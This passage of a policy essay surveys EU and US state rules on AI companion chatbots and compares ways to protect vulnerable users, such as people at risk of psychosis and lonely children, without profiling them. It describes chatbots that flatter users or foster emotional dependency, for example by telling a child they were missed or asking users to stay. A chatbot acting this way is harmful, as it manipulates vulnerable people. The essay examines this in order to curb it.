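The proposal would also ban adverts that rely on profiling with sensitive data such as health information. That would make it harder to reuse a psychosis-risk score for marketing, but the ban might not cover a score for impulsiveness. The Commission's preferred plan had included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the relevant article doesn't contain it.

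For personalised prices, the ban would apply only if a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. This protects privacy, but it again rewards traders for not knowing which consumers are minors or vulnerable.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Because the rule applies to design, nobody would have to identify which children are lonely. It is hard to decide when comfort becomes dependency, however, especially since dependency may take months to develop.

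In August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, which requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks across its users, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is therefore unclear how far they extend to a long private conversation about a user's destiny.

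### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, and its main medical privacy law mostly covers healthcare providers and insurers. But Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data. The company generally needs consent to collect this information, unless it needs the information to provide a service the person has asked for.

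States have moved faster to regulate chatbots themselves. Twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer people to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response when the signs are severe or recur.

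These crisis rules depend on what a person writes, whatever their personality. Some states extend them to eating disorders, violence or severe emotional crises. Tobey and colleagues don't list delusions among their examples, although some delusions could count as severe emotional crises.

Age is the only personal characteristic that these laws regularly use to give some users more protection. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, addresses companies' preference for not knowing their users' ages. It requires a company either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For companies that allow children, most of the new duties begin in July 2027. They include risk assessments, independent audits and turning off long-term memory by default.

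New York went further in October by enacting a ban, effective 1 January 2027, on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots' conversations with under-18s. The banned features include flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several of the categories are vague, making it hard to tell normal responsiveness from banned behavior.

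No comparable rule protects adults from flattery. A 19-year-old with early signs of psychosis is covered by little beyond the general disclosure and crisis rules. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

### Protection without a company profile

A company that wants to protect vulnerable users has at least four alternatives to keeping a personality profile:

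| Approach | Does the company need a trait profile? | Whom it could protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic models | No | Everyone | Some users will like them less |
| Responses triggered by the conversation | No | People who show signs of trouble | May come too late |
| Settings that users choose | No | People who know they are at risk | Many don't know |
| A profile on the user's device | No, the device holds it | High scorers | Predicts no better than a company's profile |

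The case for changing the model for everyone rests on an argument the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made about heart disease in 1985, that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Suppose 5 per cent of users have a trait that makes them five times as likely to be harmed as other users. They would account for only 21 per cent of the cases. Even if the company identified them perfectly and halved their risk, it would prevent about 10 per cent of all the harm. A change to the model that reduced everyone's risk by 15 per cent would prevent more.

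If the trait multiplied the risk by 50, the same small group would account for 72 per cent of cases, and targeting would look much better. No study has found an effect close to that size, though none has been able to rule one out for delusions.

Developers can also test a less sycophantic model without knowing anything about its users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for eight risky behaviours in a chatbot's replies, such as asking a user to stay because the chatbot needs them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also tests models for behaviour that may come before harm, and drew on two discussions with more than 30 psychologists. Neither measures harm itself, so a model could improve its score without making anyone safer. Judging one reply at a time, as *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* does, can also miss problems that build up slowly. In Roeingh's example, a companion tells a lonely child that it missed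 them, promises always to be there and encourages them to come back. No single message seems very harmful, but over months the child may come to depend on the companion.

A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic may lose customers to competitors, because many people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. A law requiring every company to reduce sycophancy would remove much of this problem. But a chatbot that challenged everything would be tiresome for most people and could be cruel to someone in mourning.

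Responses triggered by the conversation can catch problems that a general change to the model would miss, such as a user going three days without sleep. To notice this, a chatbot needs to remember earlier conversations, but memory can also deepen attachment and help a delusion continue from one conversation to the next. The proposed KIDS Act would stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it. A similar rule could work for adults if the company kept only a few warning signs and deleted them after a week or two.

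Settings are the best option for people who know their own risks. Someone with bipolar disorder could decide while well that, if they start sending messages all night, the chatbot should stop discussing their grand plans and suggest calling their sister. Some psychiatric patients already make similar arrangements with their doctors. Choosing the rule in advance largely avoids the objection about paternalism. Such a setting could have been useful to Ms. A before her second episode, but she had no particular reason to switch it on before her first.

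In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the Digital Fairness Act for leaving too much of the work to users. The same criticism applies to any company that offers a safety setting instead of fixing its default model. A setting works better when added to a default that is already reasonably safe.

Keeping the profile on the user's own device would reduce the risk of leaks and reuse. In California's system for checking age, a phone's operating system sends an app the user's age bracket, one of four, without sharing a date of birth. A phone could similarly send a request for "extra care" without giving a reason. If only people with psychosis used the request, it would reveal their condition, so it would be safer if many others used it too, such as people who dislike flattery. The company would still receive the user's messages and could build its own profile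 from them unless the law prohibited it.
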